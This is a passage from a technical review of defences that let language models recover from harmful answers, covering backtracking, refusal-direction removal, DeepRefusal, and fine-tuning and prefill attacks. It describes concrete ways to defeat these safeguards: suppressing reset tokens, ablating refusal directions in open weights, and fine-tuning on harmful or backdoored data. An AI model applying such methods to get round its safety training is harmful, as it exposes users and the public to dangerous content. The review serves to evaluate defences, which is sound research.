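The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and rewarded only the final turn. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model if it makes the correct decision for that type of conversation and then gives a reply. In the other, a separate classifier judges whether the reply is safe, and the model may also choose to redirect the user to something harmless.

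The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the paper's safety scores. "All sets" is the average over five collections of multi-turn attacks, and "human-written" is the one collection written by people. The second row shows the competing defence with the best average for each model.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, all sets | Llama-3.1-8B, human-written | Qwen3-8B, all sets | Qwen3-8B, human-written |
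|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.0% | 53.9% | 77.7% |
| Best competing defence | 13.7% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 38.5% |
| Assessment and decision, untrained | 33.7% | 55.7% | 28.2% | 53.1% |
| Trained with the rule | 9.6% | 41.5% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Trained with the classifier | 7.1% | 28.9% | 12.4% | 36.9% |

Asking for an assessment and a decision helped even without training, especially on Qwen, but training helped much more. The gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. Human-written attacks remained a serious problem, and on Qwen a competing defence did nearly as well against them as the better version of *ShallowDefend*, at 29.1%. The figures also depend on the judge. Across six judges, the success rate of human-written attacks on the rule-trained Qwen ranged from 11.5% to 24.8%.

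All the attacks were scripted, so the attacker's next message did not depend on the model's reply. The paper acknowledges that it did not test adaptive attackers, such as a person who changes tactics after a refusal.

The paper's follow-up experiments weaken its case against depth. On 104 final turns from held-out attacks, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with text ending in "refuse". Every reply was then safe, even from the untrained models. When they forced the decision to "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones. So the training had also changed how the models behaved after the decision, which is a form of depth.

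Next, they forced the models to decide to refuse, then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama held up well against short prefills and weakened gradually as the prefills grew longer, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. The paper treats this attack as out of scope because it assumes an attacker who controls only the user's messages.

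None of the competing defences was a recovery-trained model, so the comparison that would matter most is missing. *ShallowDefend* has an advantage when harm builds up over many turns, because the model considers the user's intent before it answers. If the model misjudges that intent, recovery training has the advantage, because the model can still stop once harm appears in its reply. Developers could try combining the two by adding training examples in which the model mistakenly decides to comply, begins a harmful reply and then refuses.

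## Can an attack suppress the recovery itself?

Most of the attacks described so far aim only to make a model comply, but an attacker who knows that the model can recover may also try to prevent the recovery. The developers of backtracking tested such an attack on their own models, and it succeeded on 27.5% of requests to Gemma-2-2B and 21.0% of requests to Llama-3-8B. An existing attack that doesn't try to prevent resets succeeded more often, so these figures are not the worst case. Someone who has the weights can suppress recovery more directly, by blocking the reset token or removing the internal signal behind refusals.

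### Why the tester should know the defence

Security researchers assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a rule usually traced to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The assumption is realistic for language models because researchers publish their methods and often the trained models too. Tests that ignore it can make a model look safer than it is. If a test searches only for prompts that make the model begin by agreeing, it can fail against a model that resets, even if other prompts would have prevented the reset.

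In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a convincing test must adapt the attack to the defence and give the attacker a large computing budget. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They also want people to try to break defences by hand, and warn that attacks can exploit automated graders' mistakes. When they tested 12 published defences this way, they bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the 12 defences used recovery training or backtracking, so the result mainly shows how much weak tests can overstate a defence's security.

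*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared training-free defences on two open models. Simply allowing the attacker ten attempts raised success rates by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one model, the fixed test had also ranked two of the defences in the wrong order.

### The adaptive test of backtracking

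Zhang, Chi and colleagues designed a search for prompts that draw out a harmful answer and make a reset unlikely at every token of that answer. They allowed up to an hour on one high-end GPU per request, about four times the usual budget for GCG. On models without backtracking, the search is just a longer run of GCG. The table gives the search's success rates and the share of answers that included a reset.

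| Training | Gemma-2-2B, success | Gemma-2-2B, resets | Llama-3-8B, success | Llama-3-8B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary | 79.5% | – | 68.0% | – |
| Supervised, with backtracking | 80.0% | 1.5% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised and preference, ordinary | 82.0% | – | 73.0% | – |
| Supervised and preference, with backtracking | 27.5% | 34.5% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Backtracking with preference training cut the success rate by about two-thirds or more. Supervised training alone gave no protection.

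Zhang and colleagues attribute the resistance to the sequential nature of backtracking, since the attack has to suppress the reset at every position. Suppose a model that is writing a harmful answer has a probability $q$ of resetting at each token, independently of the others. The chance that it writes $n$ tokens without a reset is

$$(1-q)^n$$

For a 200-token answer to finish without a reset half the time, $q$ would have to be below 0.35%. But this assumes that resets at different positions are independent, which is unlikely. A prompt that makes the whole request look acceptable could lower the probability of a reset at every position. AutoDAN may have done this to Gemma. It isn't designed to prevent resets, yet only 23.5% of Gemma's answers under AutoDAN included a reset, compared with 34.5% under the search that is.

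AutoDAN also succeeded more often, on 60.0% of requests to Gemma and 37.0% to Llama. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the worst case is at least that bad. The adaptive search didn't clearly beat ordinary GCG. Its success rate was 4.5 points lower on Gemma and 4.5 points higher on Llama, a difference of nine answers out of 200 on each model. An attacker with more knowledge and computing time should do at least as well, so the search probably missed prompts that would have worked.

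The attack apparently fell short because the adaptive search avoided many resets by steering the model away from harmful answers. Resets were less common than under ordinary GCG, falling from 53.0% to 34.5% of answers on Gemma and from 69.0% to 36.5% on Llama. But at least 38.0% of Gemma's answers and 42.5% of Llama's were safe without a reset, compared with minimums of 15.0% and 14.5% under GCG.

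The type of search may partly explain this result. The adaptive test used a gradient-guided search, and Nasr and colleagues consider searches of this kind, such as GCG, unreliable against language models. They recommend methods that work directly with text. Zhang and colleagues did not try a search over readable prompts that also aimed to prevent resets. They claim that a larger budget makes little difference, but they base this on a single fourfold increase. On the ordinary preference-trained models, that increase raised attack success by 5.0 points for Gemma and 10.5 for Llama.

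The search also treated anything the model writes after a reset as safe. Some of Llama's answers under AutoDAN were harmful despite a reset, so that assumption is correct only if the provider sends a fixed refusal after every reset. In that case, the adaptive search might be the stronger attack on Llama, but AutoDAN would still be stronger on Gemma.

### When the attacker runs the model

The adaptive test assumes that users can neither put the reset token in a prompt nor change how likely the model is to produce it. A company that hosts the model can enforce both conditions by removing the token from incoming text and, if it lets developers adjust token probabilities, by blocking changes to the reset token's probability.

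Nobody can enforce resets on a model with open weights, because whoever runs it controls the software that chooses each token and discards text after a reset. They can forbid the reset token or keep the text before it, without any search or further training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can also use other attacks, such as fine-tuning, and they don't claim to protect against all of them.

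One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much safety depends on the reset token. To study its effect on speed, they sharply lowered the token's probability in Llama-3-8B. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to roughly 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%. Backtracking training may therefore have made the answers themselves somewhat safer. They did not repeat the experiment under attack, where the loss of safety could be larger.

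A model trained on recovery examples has no special token for an attacker to block, and it can word a refusal in many ways. Its refusals may still all depend on the same signal inside the model.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the hidden states produced by harmful requests and by harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction.

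Removing the part of every hidden state that lies along this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to describe the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This single direction therefore had a causal effect on refusal and was not just correlated with it.

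Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Surface Alignment* whether recovery training still works once the refusal direction is removed. They trained several chat models on recovery examples, then recomputed the direction for each trained model and removed it. Attacks succeeded 77.4% to 80.6% of the time on the three models tested this way. With the direction in place, prefills succeeded at most 3.0% of the time on the same models. If recovery worked independently of the refusal direction, the models should have stopped partway through many of these harmful answers, but they rarely did.

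### Training without the signal

The same paper proposes DeepRefusal, which randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. The objective is otherwise the one Qi and colleagues used for recovery examples, with the same weight on safety, but the harmful prefixes are only 20 to 25 tokens long. DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability $p = 0.5$ and, within the selected layers, removes the direction at each token with the same probability. On average, it therefore removes the direction from $p^2$, or a quarter, of all combinations of layer and token.

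The data consisted of 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU. The table compares attack success after training on recovery examples alone with attack success after DeepRefusal. Both methods used the same data.

| Model | Prefill | GCG | Request disguised as code | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
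| Llama-3-8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 50.0% → 2.0% | 46.7% → 0.2% | 77.7% → 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 20.0% → 6.0% | 1.2% → 0.0% | 80.6% → 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% → 0.2% | 40.0% → 8.0% | 92.5% → 73.5% | – |
| Gemma-7B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 2.0% → 0.0% | 73.9% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 0.0% |

DeepRefusal outperformed training on recovery examples in every comparison, often by a wide margin. However, disguising requests as code still worked nearly three-quarters of the time on Mistral, and removing the refusal direction worked on over a third of requests to Llama-2. GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 24.0% to 50.0% after training on recovery examples. Ordinary refusal training on the same data raised it even more, to 62.0%, so the new data or the training procedure may have weakened Meta's original safety training.

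The two parts of DeepRefusal protect against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 without the harmful prefixes, removing the direction still never succeeded, but prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time. Training with recovery examples alone protected against prefills but not against removing the direction. Protection also depends heavily on the probability $p$. At 0.3, removing the direction still succeeded on 73.5% of requests, compared with 3.3% at 0.5 in a separate set of runs. Values above 0.5 added little protection and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

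### Is there only one direction to remove?

DeepRefusal calculates the refusal direction only once, before training. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that this ties the defence to one estimate, while an attacker can make another from different requests or a different part of the network. Xie and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by constructing the direction in five ways on Llama-3, and none achieved more than 1.3% success against DeepRefusal. However, they report this test only for Llama-3, and Llama-2 was vulnerable even to the standard version.

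An attacker could also remove one direction and then look for another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work, since it found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and some components of refusal remained after one was removed. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) ran repeated removal against several trained defences on Llama-3-8B, and the most robust of them had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%. Against their own defence, which plants a false signal for the attacker to remove, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% under a single removal to 65% under repeated removal. They do not list DeepRefusal among the defences they compared, so its rate under this attack is unknown.

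The closest evidence concerns ReFAT, an earlier method that also trains with the refusal direction removed but recalculates it as training proceeds. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) removed directions one at a time from versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model until each clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. This took four directions for the original model and nine or twelve for the ReFAT versions. That slows an attacker down, but the researchers note that removing even twenty directions takes little effort. The ReFAT models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests before any attack.

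It is uncertain whether DeepRefusal would hold out as long. When Xie and colleagues tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, an attack that removed the direction once succeeded on 75.8% of requests to Llama-3-8B. They found the recalculated directions unstable. The two studies used different models and training setups, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

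Merchan and colleagues also show how a defence can move its weak point to layers that a test doesn't search. Their method made the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests more similar. It withstood ten removals under the usual procedure, which searches only some of the layers. When they searched every layer, it failed after three, while the untrained model withstood all twenty.

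*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove the refusal signal. Recovery examples could easily include such variety. Brugere and colleagues instead reduce the difference in how the model represents harmful and harmless requests, which attackers use to estimate the refusal direction. They also train the model to refuse after an agreeable prefill, which is a form of recovery training.

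### Training on the model's own mistakes

A model trained to recover only from harmful text it didn't write may not learn to catch its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used supervised training alone to teach Llama-3-8B to backtrack. The model reset after 66.7% of prefills but almost never on plain harmful requests, even though some of its answers to those were unsafe. Some of that gap is expected, since a model is more likely to answer a request when it hasn't recognised the harm.

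Sel and colleagues designed reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback to close the gap. The model first learns the signals for backtracking through supervised training on about 300,000 examples, made by inserting a harmful passage into safe answers. One signal gives the type of harm and another gives the number of tokens to delete. The model then writes its own answers, and a second language model, the critic, looks for harmful passages in them. The reward depends on what the critic finds.

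| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Harmful answer without backtracking | −1 |
| Harmful text deleted, followed by a safe and useful continuation | +1 |
| Harmful text deleted, followed by a poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |

These rewards imply a threshold for backtracking. Suppose the text so far has probability $q$ of being harmful, a correction always succeeds, and the rest of the answer would be safe. The average reward is then $1 - 2q$ for continuing and $1.5q - 0.5$ for backtracking, so backtracking is better when $q$ is above about 43%. To keep an ideally trained model from backtracking, an attacker therefore only has to make harmful text look safe enough to fall below that threshold.

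On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, ordinary Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave harmful answers 24–28% of the time. Supervised training reduced this to 14–17%, and reinforcement learning to 1–2%. Reinforcement learning made little difference when testers inserted harmful text into the middle of an answer. Those attacks succeeded 3–6% of the time before it and 3–7% after, compared with 68–81% for the ordinary models. This would make sense if practice on mistakes a model makes itself mainly helps it recover from that kind of mistake. Even with a training critic that was 82% accurate instead of about 98%, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose only to 2–4%.

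Sel and colleagues ran an adaptive attack using the search that Zhang and colleagues had designed to suppress resets. It succeeded on 4.7% of AdvBench requests and 4.3% of HEx-PHI requests, the same rates as ordinary GCG. These rates are much lower than those for the original backtracking models, but the paper doesn't report how much compute the search used or how often the model backtracked under it.

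The paper also doesn't name the model used for its suffix results. Its four baseline figures for GCG and changed sampling settings exactly match those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while its other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. If the baselines came from the earlier paper, the comparison may be between different models, which would make the improvement hard to measure.

The borrowed search was also designed for a reset that discards the whole answer, so it doesn't target models that choose how much to delete, which can also fail by deleting too little. Sel and colleagues did not report results for AutoDAN, although it was the most successful attack on the original backtracking models.

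The method depends heavily on the backtracking signals. Preventing one of the models from producing them raised its rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 1% to 18%. A comparison model that had reinforcement learning without backtracking gave harmful answers 22% of the time. Anyone running such a model from open weights could therefore remove most of its advantage over the comparison model by blocking the signals, without searching for a prompt.

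## Does recovery survive fine-tuning?

Recovery training works by changing a model's weights, so further training can undo it. Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, for example to summarise conversations or write database queries. This can accidentally weaken the model's safety behaviour, even if the data contain nothing harmful. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model on harmful data to remove that behaviour.

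Recovery training gives limited protection against such attacks. After ordinary fine-tuning, a recovery-trained model still refuses most plain harmful requests, but it may lose most of its ability to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### Why the opening changes first

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests and answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. That rose to 22.4% after two training steps (weight updates), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

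To see which parts of the answer drove this, they split the usual fine-tuning loss by position:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the loss is large when the model gives the training token a low probability. A safety-trained model gives harmful openings very low probabilities, so the first few terms dominate the loss. A first token with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9, while a later token with a probability of one half contributes 0.7. The gradients, which determine the updates, were also much larger at the first few positions, and after a few steps the model's predictions had moved furthest from the original model's at those positions. Harmful fine-tuning reverses the changes to the opening of a response, which is where ordinary safety training mostly has its effect.

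Harmless data can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues also found large gradients at the start of the answers when they trained the model on conversation summaries and on database queries. Chat models learn to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start straight away. Changing these openings takes large updates, and they suggest that the updates also disturb the refusals, which begin at the same positions. Ten steps of fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers to 13.6% for the query data and 22.1% for the summaries. More than 600 steps raised it only slightly further, to 14.9% and 25.5%.

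Their results with a warmup support this explanation. A warmup keeps the first updates small and gradually increases their size, in this case over ten steps. It cut the share of harmful answers after training on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model learned to summarise just as well. It did not help after training on harmful examples (88.9% without it, 89.4% with it). Those examples teach the model to comply, so smaller first updates only delay the result.

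### The same training on a recovery-trained model

Qi and colleagues repeated these runs on their recovery-trained Llama-2. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model then answered harmfully, with no prefill. The obedience data train the model to adopt a wholly obedient identity. The backdoor data train it to refuse as usual unless a request contains a secret phrase, and the backdoor figures are for requests with that phrase.

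| Fine-tuning data | Original | Recovery-trained | Original, with warmup | Recovery-trained, with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

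The recovery-trained model did better in most comparisons, but harmful examples still defeated it more than half the time, and the backdoor worked almost as well on it as on the original model. A June 2024 draft of the paper described the recovery-trained model as having "better durability" against fine-tuning, but the published version has "slightly better durability", which fits the attack results.

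Recovery training probably helps less against fine-tuning attacks than against prefills. A prefill or suffix has to get past the model's behaviour at later positions, but fine-tuning on whole harmful answers changes that behaviour directly. If recovery training has made the later harmful tokens unlikely, they too will produce large gradients during fine-tuning.

Recovery examples seem to help much more when the fine-tuning data is harmless. After fine-tuning on summaries, the model trained with recovery examples gives harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But a warmup alone lowers the original model's rate to 3.8%, so a developer could get most of this benefit without recovery examples. When both models get a warmup, the original gives roughly a dozen harmful answers out of 330, compared with two for the model trained with recovery examples.

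Some of the advantage may also come from extra safety training in general. The recovery data included ordinary refusals, and the appendix has no results for a model trained only on those. Recovery training didn't make the model harder to customise. After fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model scored 42.0% on the maths test and the original scored 41.7%. The two were about equally good at summaries and queries.

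### Fifty steps on harmless instructions

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, and within 50 steps its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Qi and colleagues sent plain requests, so a model could pass by refusing from the first word, without having to recover. Even before fine-tuning, the original Llama-2 passed this test 98.5% of the time, although prefills easily defeated it. In the other test, the response already began with 100 harmful tokens, so a model could pass only by recovering. A model can therefore still refuse plain requests after fine-tuning but lose its ability to recover.

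Recovery may fade quickly because fine-tuning on Alpaca trains the model to continue its answers and, unlike recovery training, includes no safety examples to counter this. Qi and colleagues' recovery training was also brief, so 50 updates could plausibly undo much of a similar change.

Other differences between the studies may have contributed. One is the model, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested Llama-2 as well as a different model, and they describe a rapid loss of recovery when summarizing both sets of results.

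The choice of harmless data probably matters more. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. On the seven main models, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Two other instruction collections weakened refusals in 18 and 15 of 21 runs. School maths and medical exam questions had little effect, except on OLMo-2-13B, where maths raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Alpaca is therefore likely to be a harsher test than the narrow tasks Qi and colleagues used.

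Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. Training all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on instruction data raised harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4%. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used LoRA, so their result doesn't depend on an unusually aggressive kind of fine-tuning.

The fall to 10% may be somewhat exaggerated, because fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, and the test's keyword search could miss the new wording. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca answered a dangerous request by warning that the activity was "not recommended". A cleaner comparison would be to fine-tune one recovery-trained model on several harmless datasets, then use the same judge for plain requests and for prefills of different lengths.

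### Holding the first five tokens in place

If fine-tuning does most of its damage at the opening, a developer could restrict how far the opening is allowed to change. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that does this:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO objective, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The objective behaves like ordinary fine-tuning when $\beta_t$ is very small, but when $\beta_t$ is very large it only stops the model from making the training token less likely than it was before fine-tuning.

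The gradient shows what happens in between. At each position, it is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. If $r_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

Both $r_t$ and the weight start at 1. As training makes the token more likely, the weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was at the start, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training therefore almost stops changing most of the opening but continues nearly as usual in the rest of the answer.

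The table compares ordinary and constrained fine-tuning of the original Llama-2, both with a warmup. The task score is overlap with reference answers for summaries and queries, and accuracy for maths.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 89.4% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Obedience | 44.8% | 8.1% | – | – |
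| Backdoor | 80.5% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Summaries | 3.8% | 3.2% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 3.3% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School maths | 2.9% | 2.0% | 41.6% | 37.4% |

The constraint made a large difference against all three attacks. It made little difference in harmless training, because the warmup had already prevented most of the damage. The paper's main results don't show the warmup's separate contribution, because they compare constrained training that had a warmup with ordinary training that had none.

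The constraint also needs the warmup. Since the weight starts at 1, the first steps are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and can stop the model from refusing harmful requests before the constraint takes effect. Without a warmup, 29.1% of answers were harmful after training on harmful examples, and 69.6% after training on the obedience data.

The constraint reduced task performance slightly on summaries and queries but more on maths. Llama-2 scored 25.5% on maths before fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning. On Gemma-1.1-7B, it did not reduce the maths score. Applying the strong constraint to every token instead of the first five made Llama-2 very safe, but its maths score fell to 2.1%. With the weak constraint on every token, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 86.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

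Newer models gave less encouraging results. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) tested the constrained objective on four models, using training data that was one-tenth harmful examples. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 34.5% to 80.0% of the time after constrained training, compared with 77.0% to 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint's effect on learning the maths task varied a good deal between models. It prevented Qwen2.5-7B from learning the task, leaving accuracy at 56.0%, about the same as before training, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did slightly better at maths with constrained training than with ordinary training.

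These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method and doesn't mention warmup in its description of the training. It also used a different judge, so its attack success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Still, the results suggest that the original settings don't transfer reliably to other models and data.

Wang and colleagues constrain particular tokens rather than positions. They select 50 tokens, such as "cannot", that a safety-trained model is more likely than its base model to use when answering harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they penalise changes to the relative probabilities of those tokens. In the same tests, attack success on HarmBench was at most 29.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.9% on maths.

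Much of that gain came from a correction for shallow alignment. The penalty compares the model with its original version, which gives only a weak refusal signal when processing a harmful training answer. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in predictions that the original model made without seeing the user's request, which cut attack success on HarmBench from 51.5% to 10.5% in one test. A recovery-trained model might be a better basis for comparison, since it should still favour refusal after a harmful opening.

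Constraining the opening has a further weakness for deep alignment, because it leaves the later positions, where a recovery-trained model has learned to stop, almost free to change. When Qi and colleagues applied the constraint to their recovery-trained model, the results were no more consistent than on the original model. It gave 5.2% harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples and 12.7% with the backdoor. Those tests used plain requests, so they don't show whether the model could still recover from a prefill. Some fine-tuning attacks also obtain harmful answers while leaving the opening refusal intact.

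All of these constraints work only if the provider controls the training. When a customer uploads data to a fine-tuning service, the provider can choose the objective, add a warmup and inspect the data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective instead. Even provider control doesn't guarantee protection. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make the misaligned GPT model that wrote their harmful prefills, and that model answered every harmful request in their four benchmarks.

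### How well does the hidden-state probe hold up?

The probe in Any-Depth Alignment, which checks the model's hidden state at an inserted assistant header, withstood fine-tuning much better than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still detected more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it detected about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

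It did worse against attacks through the prompt. The table shows how often four of them got past the probe on Gemma-2 after training on Alpaca. Before that training, each got past it 2% of the time.

| Steps on Alpaca | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 200 | 42% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 18% | 2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 12% | 0% | 16% |

The paper describes the probe's attack success rates after fine-tuning as low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 50%. On Llama-2, no attack succeeded more than 18% of the time. Surprisingly, fine-tuning Gemma-2 on harmful answers weakened the defense less than fine-tuning it on Alpaca, with attack success reaching at most 20%. The scoring method may explain part of this, because an attack counted as successful whenever no check flagged the answer, even if the answer was harmless. A model trained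 on harmful answers probably produces more blatantly harmful text, which is easier to flag.

Cao and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They trained two sets of probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. One set used the hidden state at the last token of the user's request, and the other used the hidden state at the last token of the assistant header, just before the answer.

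The probes worked as well as before at the end of the request in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the header, they became less reliable in models where fine-tuning had weakened refusals. With the original threshold, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones, and furthest for the requests the model went on to answer.

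Fine-tuning seems to leave the information about harm largely intact but changes the state from which the model begins its answer. Any-Depth Alignment reads its signal from the header, which may be why the probe became less reliable after training on Alpaca. But Cao and colleagues measured only the state before the answer. A long harmful prefill gives the model much more evidence of harm, which could explain why the probe still caught nearly all long prefills.

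A provider could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the threshold, because at the end of the header the probes still scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 98% of the time. That separation is partly due to the choice of test requests. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, and the signal at the end of the request also weakened somewhat.

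If the fine-tuning used LoRA, the provider can also switch off the adapter during each check, so the probe reads the original model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that this made almost no difference against prefills. The results were mixed against prompt attacks on Gemma-2. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, switching off the adapter lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 50% to 38% but raised GCG's from 18% to 36%.

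### Restoring safety afterwards

Since the information about harm largely survives fine-tuning, a developer may be able to restore ordinary refusals with little or no further training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples cut attack success to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A fixed prefix, with no further training, cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% on one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.7% to 34.9% on another.

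Restoring recovery seems harder. Bach and colleagues applied their method for retraining late positions to models that had lost safety through fine-tuning, and prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time. That was better than the competing methods they tested, but well short of their claim to "restore deep safety alignment". A developer who controls the fine-tuning could instead mix recovery examples into the customer's data, so that the model trains on recovery while it learns the new task.

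## How much harmful text gets out before the model stops?

A model that stops partway through a harmful answer may already have given the user some harmful text, which is called leakage. Researchers rarely measure leakage in recovery-trained models, so the best figures come from streaming monitors, which are classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it. Three recent monitors typically flagged harmful text 5 to 17 tokens after it began. They missed 15% to 52% of harmful answers altogether, depending on how strictly the researchers limited false alarms.

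Less text may leak to the user than the model writes, because a provider can hold back the latest tokens. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing, and the provider has shown the first 40. Those 40 tokens might contain everything the user wanted, such as someone's private address, or only a restatement of the request and an offer to write a guide. A good measurement would separately report the tokens written, the tokens shown, and the useful harmful information shown. If the attacker supplied the start of the answer as a prefill, only the tokens after it count, because the attacker already had the rest.

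### What success rates leave out

An attack success rate counts each answer as either a success or a failure, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text came before a refusal. Under Qi and colleagues' grading, an answer that revealed part of a plan and then refused could count as safe. In the keyword search by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, a refusal after 40 more harmful tokens counted the same as an immediate one.

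Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens, all presumed harmful, that models wrote before starting to refuse. They found that the models tended to finish their sentence first, and that training for abrupt refusal shortened the delay only in some cases.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues chose their training fragments for backtracking with early resets in mind, but they don't report how many tokens their models wrote before resetting. In one example, the backtracking model wrote only "Sure," before the reset, while the ordinary model wrote more than 200 tokens of a violent manifesto. The paper also reports an average delay of about a second before the first useful token, but that includes time the model spent on safe text it later discarded.

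### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real model. Suppose a model that has begun a harmful answer has a probability $q$ of stopping at each token, whatever it has written so far. The average number of further harmful tokens is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

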